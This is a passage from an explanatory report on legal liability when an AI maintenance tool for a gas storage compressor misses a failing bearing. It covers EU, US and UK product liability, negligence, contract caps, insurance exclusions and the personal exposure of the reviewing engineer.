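A court first has to ask what would have happened without the defect. A sound tool would have reported a dead sensor, and the engineer would probably have kept the week-12 date. If the company's records show that the engineer sent a technician after 58 of the last 60 sensor warnings, a court can infer that another visit was likely. If they show that the engineer ignored most of the warnings, the supplier can argue that a correct output would have changed nothing.

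The court then decides whether the supplier should be legally responsible for a result that came about through someone else's choice. EU law leaves this to the member states, as long as their rules do not undermine the directive. Van Staalduinen describes an older German argument that a doctor's responsibility for a medical decision breaks the causal chain between software and harm, and objects that doctors are supposed to let diagnostic systems influence them. A Dutch theory from 1995 separates systems that direct an action, such as a pilot's instruments, from those that merely support a decision, and accepts causation only for the first kind. The compressor tool falls between the two, because it names an exact week but leaves the engineer plenty of time to disagree.

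The better argument is that a supplier of advice should expect people to follow it. The European Law Institute cites a principle from a 2020 study of software safety that treats people's foreseeable reactions, including automation bias, as part of how the software operates. A supplier can easily foresee that someone will carelessly accept a recommendation on screen. The supplier's position would be stronger if the engineer had known the sensor was dead and chosen to keep the compressor running anyway.

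Once a court accepts that the defect was a cause, Article 13 of the directive prevents the supplier from reducing its liability on the ground that a third party also contributed. The engineer is such a third party, so the supplier owes the contractor the full €1,000,000 even if the engineer was more to blame. But Article 13 does not settle whether the defect was a cause, so a supplier of an advisory tool will concentrate its defence on causation.

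A court may reduce or refuse the award because of the victim's fault. For example, the supplier might pay less if the contractor had climbed over a barrier to reach the pipework.

Decided cases offer little guidance. Van Staalduinen searched for EU product liability decisions on faulty decision-support systems and found no instructive ones. Neither Van Staalduinen's chapter nor the European Law Institute's report cites a decided case about an AI recommendation in an industrial plant.

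The closest case concerns the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, which killed 71 people. A collision-avoidance system directed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's earlier instruction to descend. Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the system was defective and its manufacturer liable. It applied the law of New Jersey and Arizona, but remarked that the rule now in Article 13 would have applied if Spanish law had governed the case. The judgment shows that a human decision need not break the chain of causation, although a crew with seconds to respond to a cockpit warning has much less room for judgement than an expert reviewing a maintenance date.

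### Losses the directive does not cover

The contractor can recover medical costs and lost income, plus compensation for pain if national law allows it. The directive sets no upper limit on compensation, does not let national law set one, and prevents suppliers from using a contract to exclude their liability to the victim. A health insurer that has paid the hospital can take over that part of the claim.

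Property that its owner uses only for professional purposes is excluded, such as the storage company's wrecked compressor or a paint sprayer that the contractor uses only at work. A phone that the contractor uses both at work and at home is covered. The exclusion for data is broader and applies even if the owner used the data only partly for work.

The contractor normally has three years to start proceedings, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the supplier placed the tool on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

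### The claim against the storage company

The EU has no common rules on negligence, so the details vary by country, but the contractor usually has to show that the storage company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The company is generally liable for its engineers' carelessness at work. A judge can also find the company itself at fault, for instance if it gave an engineer 60 recommendations a shift and no time to check them.

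American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent. In the earlier example of 500 monitored machines, about one in 1,000 machines without an alert was about to fail. Suppose that a failure has a one-in-20 chance of injuring someone and that an injury costs €1,000,000. The expected harm from trusting a reassuring output is then

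0.001 × 0.05 × €1,000,000 = €50

A handheld reading that detects nine failing bearings in ten would prevent €45 of this. If the reading costs €30, the company should take it, though the margin is only €15. English courts weigh the same factors without a formula, and few judges anywhere would let such a small difference decide an injury case.

The company's own documents are likely to matter more. Its procedure required the reading, and its records show that the engineer did not take it. Breaking an internal rule is not automatically negligent, but a shortcut that the company itself had judged unsafe is hard to defend. Other records could show that reviewers accepted nearly 100 percent of the tool's recommendations or spent eight seconds on a review. If the tool is high-risk, a breach of the AI Act's duty to assign competent people to oversee it could also support the claim.

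A careful review protects the storage company but not the supplier. Suppose the engineer had taken the reading and the meter had wrongly shown a healthy bearing. The company would probably not have been negligent, but the tool would still have been defective. But if the tool had met the public's reasonable expectations, the contractor might recover nothing from either the company or the supplier. Van Staalduinen calls this a liability gap and notes that it can grow as professionals reasonably rely on systems they do not fully understand.

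In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier by harmonising some rules on disclosure and proof. The Commission formally withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal makes little difference to the contractor, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision.

### Claims in the United States

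Most American states have strict liability for defective products, but the standard summaries of the law refer to tangible products. According to the European Law Institute, courts no longer rule out treating software as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a mushroom guide was not a product, although two readers who relied on it needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the book from aircraft charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. The compressor tool is more like the charts than the mushroom guide.

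An American supplier could argue that the engineer's decision was an intervening cause, meaning a later act that relieves the supplier of responsibility, but foreseeable carelessness usually does not relieve it. Van Staalduinen notes that English law is similar, in that anyone who creates a danger must expect others to set it off carelessly, though not deliberately.

Two further defences depend on the engineer's knowledge. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a drug manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Under the sophisticated-user defence, a supplier need not warn skilled users of dangers they already know or should know. A software supplier could argue similarly if it were accused only of failing to warn the contractor that the tool can misread a dead sensor. Neither defence rebuts a claim that the tool should have detected the dead sensor.

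Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or blame one another. The law makes little difference to claims involving advisory tools, because a supplier that wants to avoid liability will blame the engineer instead of the AI.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. A broader draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, circulated in March 2026. Neither had become law by June 2026, when the European Law Institute described them.

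### When workers cannot sue their employer

In most American states, workers' compensation insurance pays injured employees without proof of fault. It covers medical treatment and part of their wages but usually doesn't compensate them for pain. In return, employees generally cannot sue their employer for negligence. They can still sue outside companies, which makes a software supplier a likely defendant.

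If the oil had hit one of the storage company's own operators, that operator could therefore sue the supplier but normally not the company. The painter works for another firm and may be able to sue both, but some states extend the employer's immunity to the company that hired the contractor. California courts also generally bar claims by a contractor's workers against the hiring company, unless that company concealed a hazard or kept control of the work in a way that contributed to the injury.

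Germany's statutory accident insurance similarly compensates workers and protects employers from most claims. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, injured employees can sue their employer. If a defect in equipment the employer provided injures an employee, and the defect is someone else's fault, a 1969 British law treats the employer as negligent. It is unclear whether software in a supplier's cloud counts as equipment.

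### Claims in Great Britain

The new EU directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs defective products. The Act was written for physical goods, and it is uncertain whether it covers software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, has been reviewing the Act.

In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a fractured hip implant, the English High Court held that a surgeon's involvement as an expert intermediary was relevant to how much safety people could expect, but did not give the manufacturer an automatic defence. A reviewing engineer's involvement would probably have a similar effect in a claim about the compressor tool.

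In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, consulted on a draft legal statement about harm caused by AI. The draft starts from the premise that an AI has no legal personality, so people and companies are responsible under the ordinary rules. Such statements do not bind the courts, though judges have cited the group's earlier work.

### Dividing a loss of €1,000,000

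Suppose a court finds both defendants liable and assigns 40 percent of the responsibility to the supplier and 60 percent to the storage company, because the engineer skipped the reading.

Under joint and several liability, the contractor can claim the whole €1,000,000 from either defendant. If the supplier pays in full, it can then demand €600,000 from the storage company. Under several liability, each defendant owes the contractor only its own share. The two systems produce the same result unless one defendant cannot pay or is immune.

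| Situation | Contractor receives, joint and several | Supplier finally bears | Contractor receives, several only | Supplier finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | €1,000,000 | €400,000 | €1,000,000 | €400,000 |
| Storage company is insolvent | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Supplier is insolvent | €1,000,000 | €0 | €600,000 | €0 |
| Storage company is immune | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €400,000 | €400,000 |
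| Contractor is 10 percent at fault | €900,000 | €360,000 | €900,000 | €360,000 |

The row on immunity leaves out workers' compensation benefits and assumes the supplier cannot recover from the immune company either. The last row assumes both defendants can pay and splits the remaining €900,000 between them in the same 40:60 ratio.

In the EU, Article 13 makes the supplier liable for the full amount, and national law determines how much the supplier can recover from a negligent plant company. British courts also hold each wrongdoer liable in full and then divide the loss fairly between them. American states differ. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the full amount only if it bears more than half the responsibility. The contractor could therefore collect the full amount from the storage company but only €400,000 from the supplier.

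When an employer is immune, German courts have traditionally reduced the victim's claim against an outside company by the employer's share. An injured employee would then have a claim of €400,000 against the supplier. This reduction is hard to reconcile with Article 13 when the outside company is liable for a defective product.

The contract between the supplier and the storage company can change how they ultimately split the compensation, and insurance may pay either share, but neither the contract nor the insurance can reduce what they owe the contractor.

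### When the tool was right and the engineer overrode it

Now suppose the sensor works. The tool warns that the bearing is failing and recommends maintenance in three weeks instead of twelve. The engineer rejects the recommendation, the bearing fails in week five, and the oil injures the same contractor.

The contractor has little chance against the software supplier, because the tool gave the right advice. A claim might still succeed if the tool presented the warning so badly that engineers were likely to miss it, or had raised so many false alarms that they predictably stopped reading them. The Überlingen crew also acted against a correct instruction, and the manufacturer still lost. But a confusing display is a weak argument when a plant engineer had three weeks to consider the warning.

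The main claim is against the storage company. The rejected warning is strong evidence that the company knew of the danger, but it does not prove negligence. The court has to judge the decision by what the engineer knew at the time, not by the bearing's later failure.

In the 500-machine example, the chance of failure was 15 percent after an alert. It rose to 77 percent if a second reading confirmed the fault and fell to 2 percent if that reading looked normal. With the same one-in-20 chance of injury and a €20,000 early maintenance visit, the Learned Hand formula gives these results.

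| What the engineer knows | Expected cost of injury | What reasonable care requires |
|---|---|---|
| The tool raised an alert | €7,500 | A €30 handheld reading |
| The meter confirmed the fault | €38,500 | Early maintenance for €20,000 |
| The meter read normal | €1,000 | No early maintenance |

The figures exclude damage to the compressor, which might justify early maintenance on commercial grounds. They show that an engineer can reasonably override a tool that later proves right, provided the engineer checked first. An engineer who dismissed the alert without taking a reading ignored an expected loss of €7,500 to save €30.

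Rejecting an alert without checking it is therefore much harder to defend than accepting a reassuring output without checking it, where the expected loss was only €50. This is fair, because the alert gives the company a specific reason to look. But this difference also gives engineers a reason to protect themselves by accepting every warning, even when a normal reading would justify rejecting one. The record that the review procedure already requires can counter this, because it is the company's best evidence if an engineer rejects a warning and turns out to be wrong.

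The reversed facts are worst for the storage company's own employees in places where employers are immune from their suits. An operator injured by the oil could not sue over the software, because it was not defective, and normally could not sue the company for ignoring the warning. The operator would receive only workers' compensation unless another product, such as the bearing or the seal, was defective.

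## Dividing the loss between supplier, plant company and insurer

The bearing failure that injured the contractor also stops the storage company from injecting gas. Suppose the company loses €100,000 a day for the 50 days the compressor is out of action, or €5,000,000 in all. The EU product liability directive does not cover this loss, because it compensates only individuals. American courts reach a similar result for a different reason. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the turbines of four supertankers broke down and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that the companies chartering the ships could not use product liability to recover repair costs and lost income, and had to rely on their contracts.

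A company can sometimes sue for negligence or a defective product when the product damages other property, such as a compressor bought separately from the software. But suppliers usually write their contractual limits on liability to cover those claims too. Losses from stopped production, wrecked machines and spoiled batches therefore fall mostly on the company that must bear them under the contract, and then on its insurer.

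### Caps, exclusions and the duty to verify

Siemens' *Universal Customer Agreement* (2024) limits the company's liability for subscription software to the fees for the 12 months before the first event that led to the claim. It also excludes liability for "loss of production", interrupted operations and lost profits, even if they were foreseeable. The customer has two years to bring a claim. In its general software agreement, Emerson (2024), which now owns AspenTech, caps its liability at the average annual fee and also excludes lost profits.

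Suppliers set such low caps because a single fault can cause losses greater than their annual revenue. A supplier with 100 customers, each paying €200,000 a year, has annual revenue of €20 million. If one faulty update stopped production at ten of those customers for 50 days each, they could lose €50 million between them.

The same suppliers make the customer responsible for how it uses an output. Emerson's customers are "solely responsible" for decisions based on its software's recommendations, and Rockwell Automation's *Software and Cloud Services Agreement* (2026) gives its customers "complete responsibility". Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2026) require the customer to review an output for accuracy, completeness and suitability before relying on it. Under its *Industrial AI Assistant Service Description* (2026), AVEVA supplies a chat assistant "with all faults" and leaves users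 to check its answers.

AVEVA (2025) requires customers of two other products, a design program and one that handles laser scans, to validate AI outputs "independently" before use. An engineer who only rereads the tool's explanation would probably not meet that requirement.

Some contracts prohibit certain uses. Law Insider, an online library of contracts, reproduces an AVEVA clause that bars customers from using the software without written consent where a failure could cause death, serious injury or severe damage. The clause in Siemens' *High Risk Use* is narrower, covering dangerous systems that depend on the software working properly. The compressor's separate shutdown device would help the storage company here, as it does with classification. If the clause did apply, the customer would have to cover third-party claims against Siemens, which could include a claim by an injured contractor.

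These clauses use "high risk" in their own sense. The September 2025 version of Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use* referred to the AI Act instead. Under those terms, Siemens did not intend its AI services for high-risk uses under Article 6, and customers planning such a use had to notify it. Siemens left this out of the August 2026 version, although its British website still carried the older one in mid-November. The difference can affect classification, because the European Commission would also look at contracts and terms of service when establishing a tool's intended purpose. A plant company should therefore keep a copy of the version it accepted.

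### How a duty to verify shifts the loss

Without a duty to verify, the storage company would argue that a bearing monitor that cannot recognise a dead sensor is unfit for its purpose. The supplier would reply that the engineer should have noticed the dead sensor, and a court might divide the loss between the supplier and the storage company.

If the contract requires an engineer to check the AI's recommendations, the supplier can argue that it promised only a suggestion to be checked, so a wrong suggestion is not a breach. If the company proves some other breach, a court can more easily justify a large deduction from its damages, because by skipping the handheld reading the engineer failed to do what the company had agreed to do.

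Despite the duty, the supplier is still bound by its promises about what the software does. Siemens, for example, warrants that its cloud services will work substantially as their documentation describes. If the documentation for a bearing monitor described an alarm for frozen sensors, a missing alarm would breach that warranty whatever the engineer did. The customer's remedy would still be small. Siemens may try to restore the service or, if that is not commercially reasonable, end the order and refund the unused part of the fee. A plant company therefore needs a precise description of the function and an adequate remedy.

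### When courts refuse to apply the limits

Courts often enforce liability limits between businesses, and a plant company should budget on that assumption. The exceptions depend on the governing law.

German courts review standard terms even when both parties are companies. A supplier cannot use such terms to exclude liability for gross negligence. If it breaches a central duty of the contract, it normally cannot limit damages to less than the typical, foreseeable loss. A cap of €200,000 would be vulnerable, because weeks of lost production are a typical result of a compressor failure. Siemens' *Solutions Supplemental Terms (AGB Germany)* limit claims for delay, except in cases of intent, gross negligence or negligent injury. Terms that the parties genuinely negotiated are exempt from this review. In 2025 Germany's governing parties agreed to loosen the review for contracts between large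 companies, so a buyer should check the law in force when it signs.

A German plant's contract may also be governed by foreign law. When the seller is a European Siemens company, Siemens' general agreement applies Swiss law and sends disputes to arbitration in Zurich. Swiss law does not let a supplier exclude liability for gross negligence in advance, but its statute on unfair standard terms protects only consumers. A German court would still apply Germany's mandatory rules to a purely German deal, but lawyers disagree about whether arbitrators must do the same.

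In England, a limit on liability in standard terms has to be reasonable, and courts reached opposite results in two software cases. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a program overstated a city's population, so the council set its local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The courts refused to apply a cap of £100,000, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a company claimed about £5.5 million over a failed business system that had cost about £105,000. The Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price, because experienced businesspeople of similar bargaining power had negotiated the deal. A large energy company with its own lawyers seems closer to the buyer in *Watford* than to the council in *St Albans*.

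Gross negligence means an unusually serious lack of care. A developer who never thought of frozen sensors may have been merely careless. But suppose three other customers had reported that the tool read dead sensors as healthy bearings, and the supplier told nobody. The storage company would then have a strong argument, at least in Germany, for setting the cap aside if it could get those reports.

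Sales claims can also undermine a disclaimer. Siemens' general agreement treats statements about features as "technical information, not a warranty or guarantee", and Rockwell Automation also gives no warranty through its marketing. These clauses protect a supplier from claims over an optimistic brochure, but not from claims of fraud. In *BSkyB v EDS* (2010), a supplier won a contract for a customer-service system by lying about how quickly it could deliver. The English High Court held that a £30 million liability cap did not protect the supplier, and the case settled for £318 million. A salesperson who knowingly invents a detection rate exposes the supplier to the same kind of liability.

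The hardest case is one in which the supplier knew that nobody could carry out the review. Suppose its proposal promised savings from cutting the monitoring team to one engineer, and it set the tool to produce 400 recommendations a shift. The supplier should not be able to rely on a duty to review that its own design made impossible to fulfil, and a German court could reach that result by applying the requirement of good faith. The supplier would answer that the plant company decides how many people it employs and agreed to the duty. That answer is convincing if the company later cut the team on its own initiative, but much less so if the supplier planned the workload. Both sides should write the expected number of outputs and the time for each review into the contract.

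### Written agreements under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk tool and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, component or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Union extended this requirement to suppliers of AI models in 2026. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model.

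If the compressor tool were high-risk and ran on another company's forecasting model, its supplier would need such an agreement with that company, but the storage company would not be a party to it. Article 25(4) does not cover the contract between a provider and an ordinary deployer, and it does not determine who pays for a loss. A plant company benefits directly only if it is itself the provider, for example because it built the tool in-house from bought components. The Commission may also limit Article 25 for some regulated products, as it may with Article 14.

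A deployer therefore has to negotiate for most of what it needs.

### What a plant company should ask for

Suppliers know which terms protect a buyer because they ask for them when they buy. AVEVA (2026) forbids its own suppliers to exclude AI from their liability and makes them warrant that an AI system will meet the agreed performance benchmarks. The *Conditions of Purchase* (2025) of evosoft, which belongs to Siemens, override any limits on liability or use in a supplier's data sheets and technical documents.

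A plant company that copied evosoft's clause could argue that restrictions in the compressor tool's manual did not bind it. The company should still follow those restrictions, because they affect safety and classification.

The first thing to request is a list of known failure modes, covering what the tool does with a frozen sensor, a new impeller or a load outside its training data. A provider of a high-risk tool must describe foreseeable risks in its instructions. For other tools, the buyer can ask for the list before signing and for updates whenever another customer finds a new failure. A promise to pass on failure reports also helps the buyer in a dispute, because the supplier cannot easily justify withholding one.

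Notice of model changes matters because a reviewer's experience of the old version may not apply to the new one. Emerson reserves the right to change its cloud software at its sole discretion for purposes such as quality or competitiveness. GE Vernova's *Amendment* (2026), a standard addition to its supplier contracts, requires 30 days' written notice of any material change to a model, its data or its parameters. If the change would materially alter the features, GE Vernova may postpone it, opt out or cancel the order. A plant could use the 30 days to run both versions on old data.

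AVEVA requires its suppliers to keep logs for at least six months, which is short for a compressor, and to hand them over in a machine-readable format. Siemens gives customers 30 days after the contract ends to retrieve their data and may then delete it, so a plant company that cancels after an accident could lose its evidence. The EU's Data Act, in force for most purposes since September 2025, gives users access to the raw readings from connected equipment but not to what a model inferred from them, so the contract has to cover the recommendations separately.

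After an incident, the plant company needs access to people as well as records. GE Vernova's suppliers must report a serious AI incident within 72 hours and help to investigate it. AVEVA asks for a written explanation of a non-conforming system within 24 hours and a correction within 15 days. These deadlines are little help to an operator with a vibrating compressor, who needs to be able to reach someone by telephone, even at night.

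GE Vernova requires its suppliers to compensate it for operational failures they cause, but even it accepts the existing liability cap unless they were grossly negligent or worse. A smaller buyer is unlikely to get a supplier to accept unlimited liability and would do better to ask for a higher cap that expressly includes lost production.

Copying a large buyer's terms has its own risks. GE Vernova forbids suppliers to train models on its data, which protects its secrets, but the same ban in a contract for the compressor tool would stop the supplier from training the model on the bearing fault it had just missed. Rockwell Automation bars customers from using its software for "benchmarking or other competitive purposes", so a plant that wants to test its tool should get written permission.

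Whether a concession takes effect also depends on which document contains it. Siemens and Rockwell Automation give the order form priority over their general terms, so a higher cap in the order is effective. AVEVA's *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) for American customers take priority over the order form, so a buyer has to amend the general terms instead.

### How insurers treat AI

Property insurance normally pays for sudden physical damage. With business interruption cover, it also pays for income lost while the damaged plant is out of action. Cover for mechanical breakdown often requires an additional policy. An engineer's ordinary carelessness does not usually prevent payment. But if the tool had recommended a poor temperature that cut a week's output without damaging anything, ordinary business interruption cover would normally pay nothing.

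A policy that does not mention AI can still exclude losses caused by AI errors. In 2019 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, published two clauses, LMA5400 and LMA5401, that exclude "cyber incidents" from property policies. The definition includes errors in using or operating a computer system, even if no hacker is involved. An insurer could argue that an AI tool makes such an error when it misreads a frozen sensor. LMA5400 restores cover for a resulting fire or explosion, but not for other damage, such as a broken bearing.

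General liability insurance pays claims by other people, such as the injured contractor, and does not cover the company's own lost production. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in these policies from January 2026. It defines generative AI as a system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. A chat assistant clearly fits this definition, but a model that produces only a load and a maintenance date may not.

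Professional indemnity insurance covers software suppliers and consulting engineers whose mistakes cost a client money. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for such policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. It extends to claims about inadequate AI procedures or training, which could include claims about a badly run review. By November 2025 AIG, Great American and Berkley had all asked American regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its own. A plant company should ask for the supplier's policy, including any exclusions, because a promise to pay €2,000,000 is worth little from a small company without insurance.

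Human review of the output does not restore cover under either Verisk's or Berkley's exclusion. Review is more likely to matter because of what the company told the insurer about it when buying the policy. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer can refuse all claims if the company deliberately or recklessly misdescribed its review. If the mistake was merely careless and the insurer would have charged €125,000 instead of €100,000, it can reduce the payment to 80 percent of the claim. Some insurers may also make review a condition of the policy. An English insurer cannot rely on a breach of that condition if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, but skipping the handheld reading clearly did increase it.

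A broad exclusion can defeat a claim even when a person was also at fault. In 1963 a fire destroyed the Harbutt's Plasticine factory near Bath, England. The supplier, Wayne Tank, had installed a heated pipe for molten wax, made of unsuitable plastic and fitted with a useless thermostat. A Wayne Tank employee switched on the heating without testing it and left it unattended overnight. The contract limited damages to the price of £2,330, but the Court of Appeal awarded nearly £150,000, on reasoning that the House of Lords later rejected.

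Wayne Tank then claimed on its liability policy, which excluded damage caused by goods the company had supplied. Wayne Tank argued that the employee's carelessness had caused the fire. In 1973 the Court of Appeal held that the defective equipment was the main cause, and that the exclusion would have applied even if the two causes had been equal. An insurer with an AI exclusion could rely on the same reasoning in the case of the frozen sensor and the engineer who skipped the reading.

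Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy at Lloyd's for losses from underperforming models. Such cover needs an agreed measure of performance, so a company that already records its tool's detection and false-alarm rates has an advantage.

### A production loss of €5,000,000

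The storage company pays €200,000 a year for the compressor tool, and the supplier's liability is capped at one year's fee. The storage company's business interruption policy covers losses after the first ten days, which come to €4,000,000 of the €5,000,000 total. The alternative policy is identical except that it excludes losses arising from the use of AI. The figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of repairing the compressor.

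| Contract with the supplier | Supplier pays | Insurer bears, no AI exclusion | Company bears, no AI exclusion | Company bears, AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes lost production | €0 | €4,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €5,000,000 |
| Covers lost production up to the cap | €200,000 | €4,000,000 | €800,000 | €4,800,000 |
| Court rejects both limits and holds supplier 40 percent responsible | €2,000,000 | €3,000,000 | €0 | €3,000,000 |

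Under terms like Siemens's, the company is in the first row. It does not receive even the €200,000, because the exclusion removes lost production before the cap applies.

An insurer that has paid can usually pursue the supplier in the company's place, subject to the same contractual limits. The table follows the German rule that money from the supplier first covers the company's uninsured loss. Under English law, the insurer generally recovers its money first, so in the last row the company would bear €1,000,000 and the insurer €2,000,000.

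If the company expects such a loss once in 100 years, removing the AI exclusion is worth an average of €40,000 a year in the first row. If the company cannot get it removed, a contract that covers lost production up to €2,000,000 is worth €20,000 a year at the same rate, a tenth of the tool's fee, provided the supplier can pay. A company that could not survive losing €5,000,000 should be willing to pay more than these averages.

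## The personal position of the engineer or operator

Contracts and insurance divide the financial losses between companies. The reliability engineer who accepted the later maintenance date without taking the handheld reading can also lose savings, a professional licence or a job, or, in the worst case, go to prison.

| Exposure | Who decides | Usual trigger | Must there be harm? | Can the employer bear it instead? |
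|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Civil court | Carelessness that causes a loss | Yes | Usually |
| Professional discipline | Licensing or membership body | Breach of professional standards | No | No |
| Dismissal | Employer, sometimes subject to a tribunal | Breach of duties at work | No | No |
| Prosecution | Prosecutor and criminal court | Carelessness that kills or injures, or sometimes only endangers | Not always | No |

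### Damages and the employer

The storage company is liable for its engineer's carelessness even if the company itself did nothing wrong, a rule known as vicarious liability. The burned contractor will therefore sue the company, which has money and insurance. In many countries the contractor could also sue the engineer, but would seldom gain anything by it.

The employer might then try to recover the money from the engineer. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who was working with him. The employer's insurer sued the driver in the employer's name to recover the compensation, and the House of Lords allowed the claim. The result was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct.

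In Germany, the labour courts themselves limit these claims. An employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence and normally the whole loss for gross negligence or intent. The courts can reduce the amount for gross negligence if it is out of proportion to the employee's pay. In 2010 the Federal Labour Court considered the case of a cleaner at a radiology practice who tried to silence an alarm on an MRI scanner but pressed the emergency button that shut down its magnet. The damage exceeded €30,000, and the cleaner had to pay €3,840, a year's wages from that job.

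If a court limited the liability of a reliability engineer earning €5,000 a month in the same way, the engineer would owe €60,000 of the storage company's €5,000,000 production loss, or 1.2 percent. There is no fixed cap, so another court could set a different figure.

Germany's limits on employee liability apply only between employee and employer. If a contractor sues the engineer directly, the engineer can ask the employer to cover the employer's share, but that right is worth little if the company is insolvent. A self-employed consultant who reviews an AI tool's output has none of this protection and needs professional indemnity insurance.

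### Discipline, dismissal and prosecution

A professional body can discipline only the people it licenses or registers. Canadian engineers generally need a provincial licence. Most American states exempt many engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, and in the UK registration is voluntary for most engineering work. Control-room operators are usually neither licensed nor registered, though American nuclear reactor operators need a personal licence. NSPE, the US National Society of Professional Engineers, wants anyone who oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Those standards would then apply to many reviewers who are now accountable only to their employer.

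The rules on dismissal depend heavily on the country. A German employer usually has to give a warning before dismissing someone for carelessness. An English tribunal asks whether the employer acted reasonably, and may decide it did not if managers knew that everyone skipped the handheld reading but let it continue. In most American states an employer needs no reason, as long as the dismissal does not break specific laws, such as those against discrimination or retaliation.

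Criminal law also varies by country. In Germany, ordinary negligence that injures someone can be a crime. In England, manslaughter by negligence requires gross negligence and a death. But under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employees commit an offence if they fail to take reasonable care of other people's safety, even if nobody is hurt.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows what such a prosecution can involve for employees, who must answer the charges personally even if their employer pays for a defence lawyer. In 2010, two BP supervisors on the drilling rig accepted a mistaken explanation for abnormal pressure readings from a well that was not properly sealed. The well blew out and 11 people died. Prosecutors charged both supervisors with manslaughter in 2012 but dropped those charges three years later. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and received probation,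 and a jury acquitted the other. BP itself pleaded guilty to manslaughter.

### Responsible charge

In the United States, a licensed engineer who signs and seals a design must have been in "responsible charge" of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as being actively involved from conception to completion, and either making the engineering decisions or supervising the people who make them. Reading a finished document without having taken part in its development is not enough.

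NSPE's ethics board applied the rule to AI in Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer who no longer had a mentor to check their work used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to produce design plans for the same site. The engineer checked the report against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

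The board accepted the use of AI for both jobs but found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the plans. It also criticised the report because the engineer had put the client's confidential information into an open tool without permission and left out technical citations. The client found the errors in the plans at the draft stage, so the breach of professional ethics injured no one.

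Read literally, NSPE's definition would rule out most expert review, because the reviewer normally sees a finished recommendation. The board's comparison of AI to an engineering intern suggests that an engineer can comply by setting the guidelines and constraints, challenging the AI's output, and accepting it only after understanding it. At the gas storage site, the engineer could specify the surge limit before the tool makes any recommendations and test how it handles a dead sensor. The comparison is limited because an intern can explain why they chose week 20 and may remember the correction next time. Accepting a maintenance date rarely requires a seal, so the rule is more useful to a plant engineer as a standard of good practice than as a direct legal duty.

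### Professional guidance on AI

Other engineering bodies agree that the engineer remains responsible, but they differ on how well the engineer must understand the tool. Policy Statement 573 of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) states that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from Alberta's regulator, APEGA, tells engineers to treat AI results like those from a calculator or lookup table, and not to use AI if they cannot judge its risks and the validity of its results.

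The guidance *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (Engineers and Geoscientists British Columbia, 2024), which Ontario's regulator has also adopted, covers predictive maintenance and process optimisation. It tells engineers not to rely on an AI output where safety or the environment is at risk unless they understand the reasoning behind it. Taken strictly, this would exclude many neural networks in those cases, because even their developers cannot fully trace their reasoning.

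The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, requires engineers to review a tool's outputs independently before relying on them if nobody can inspect its logic. The guideline expressly covers monitoring and control systems, and it does not let engineers use software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings. When somebody complains, the regulator's committee looks for evidence that the engineer investigated the supplier, verified the results, exercised professional oversight and disclosed the use of AI. PEGNL leaves civil liability to the courts.

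PEGNL also requires engineering firms to provide training and resources and to audit their AI systems. An engineer who does not have enough time for a review can therefore argue that the firm broke the guideline too, but the engineer is still in breach.

European bodies hold a similar position but have less power to enforce it. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) states that responsibility for signing off work is personal and cannot be delegated to a tool. For safety-critical uses, it recommends formal verification and an independent review. In the UK, the Engineering Council's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026), issued with the Royal Academy of Engineering, asks engineers to consider the risks of AI fully and to report unsafe practice. The two organisations describe these as principles rather than rules, and accept that individual engineers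 cannot resolve some ethical problems alone.

### The moral crumple zone

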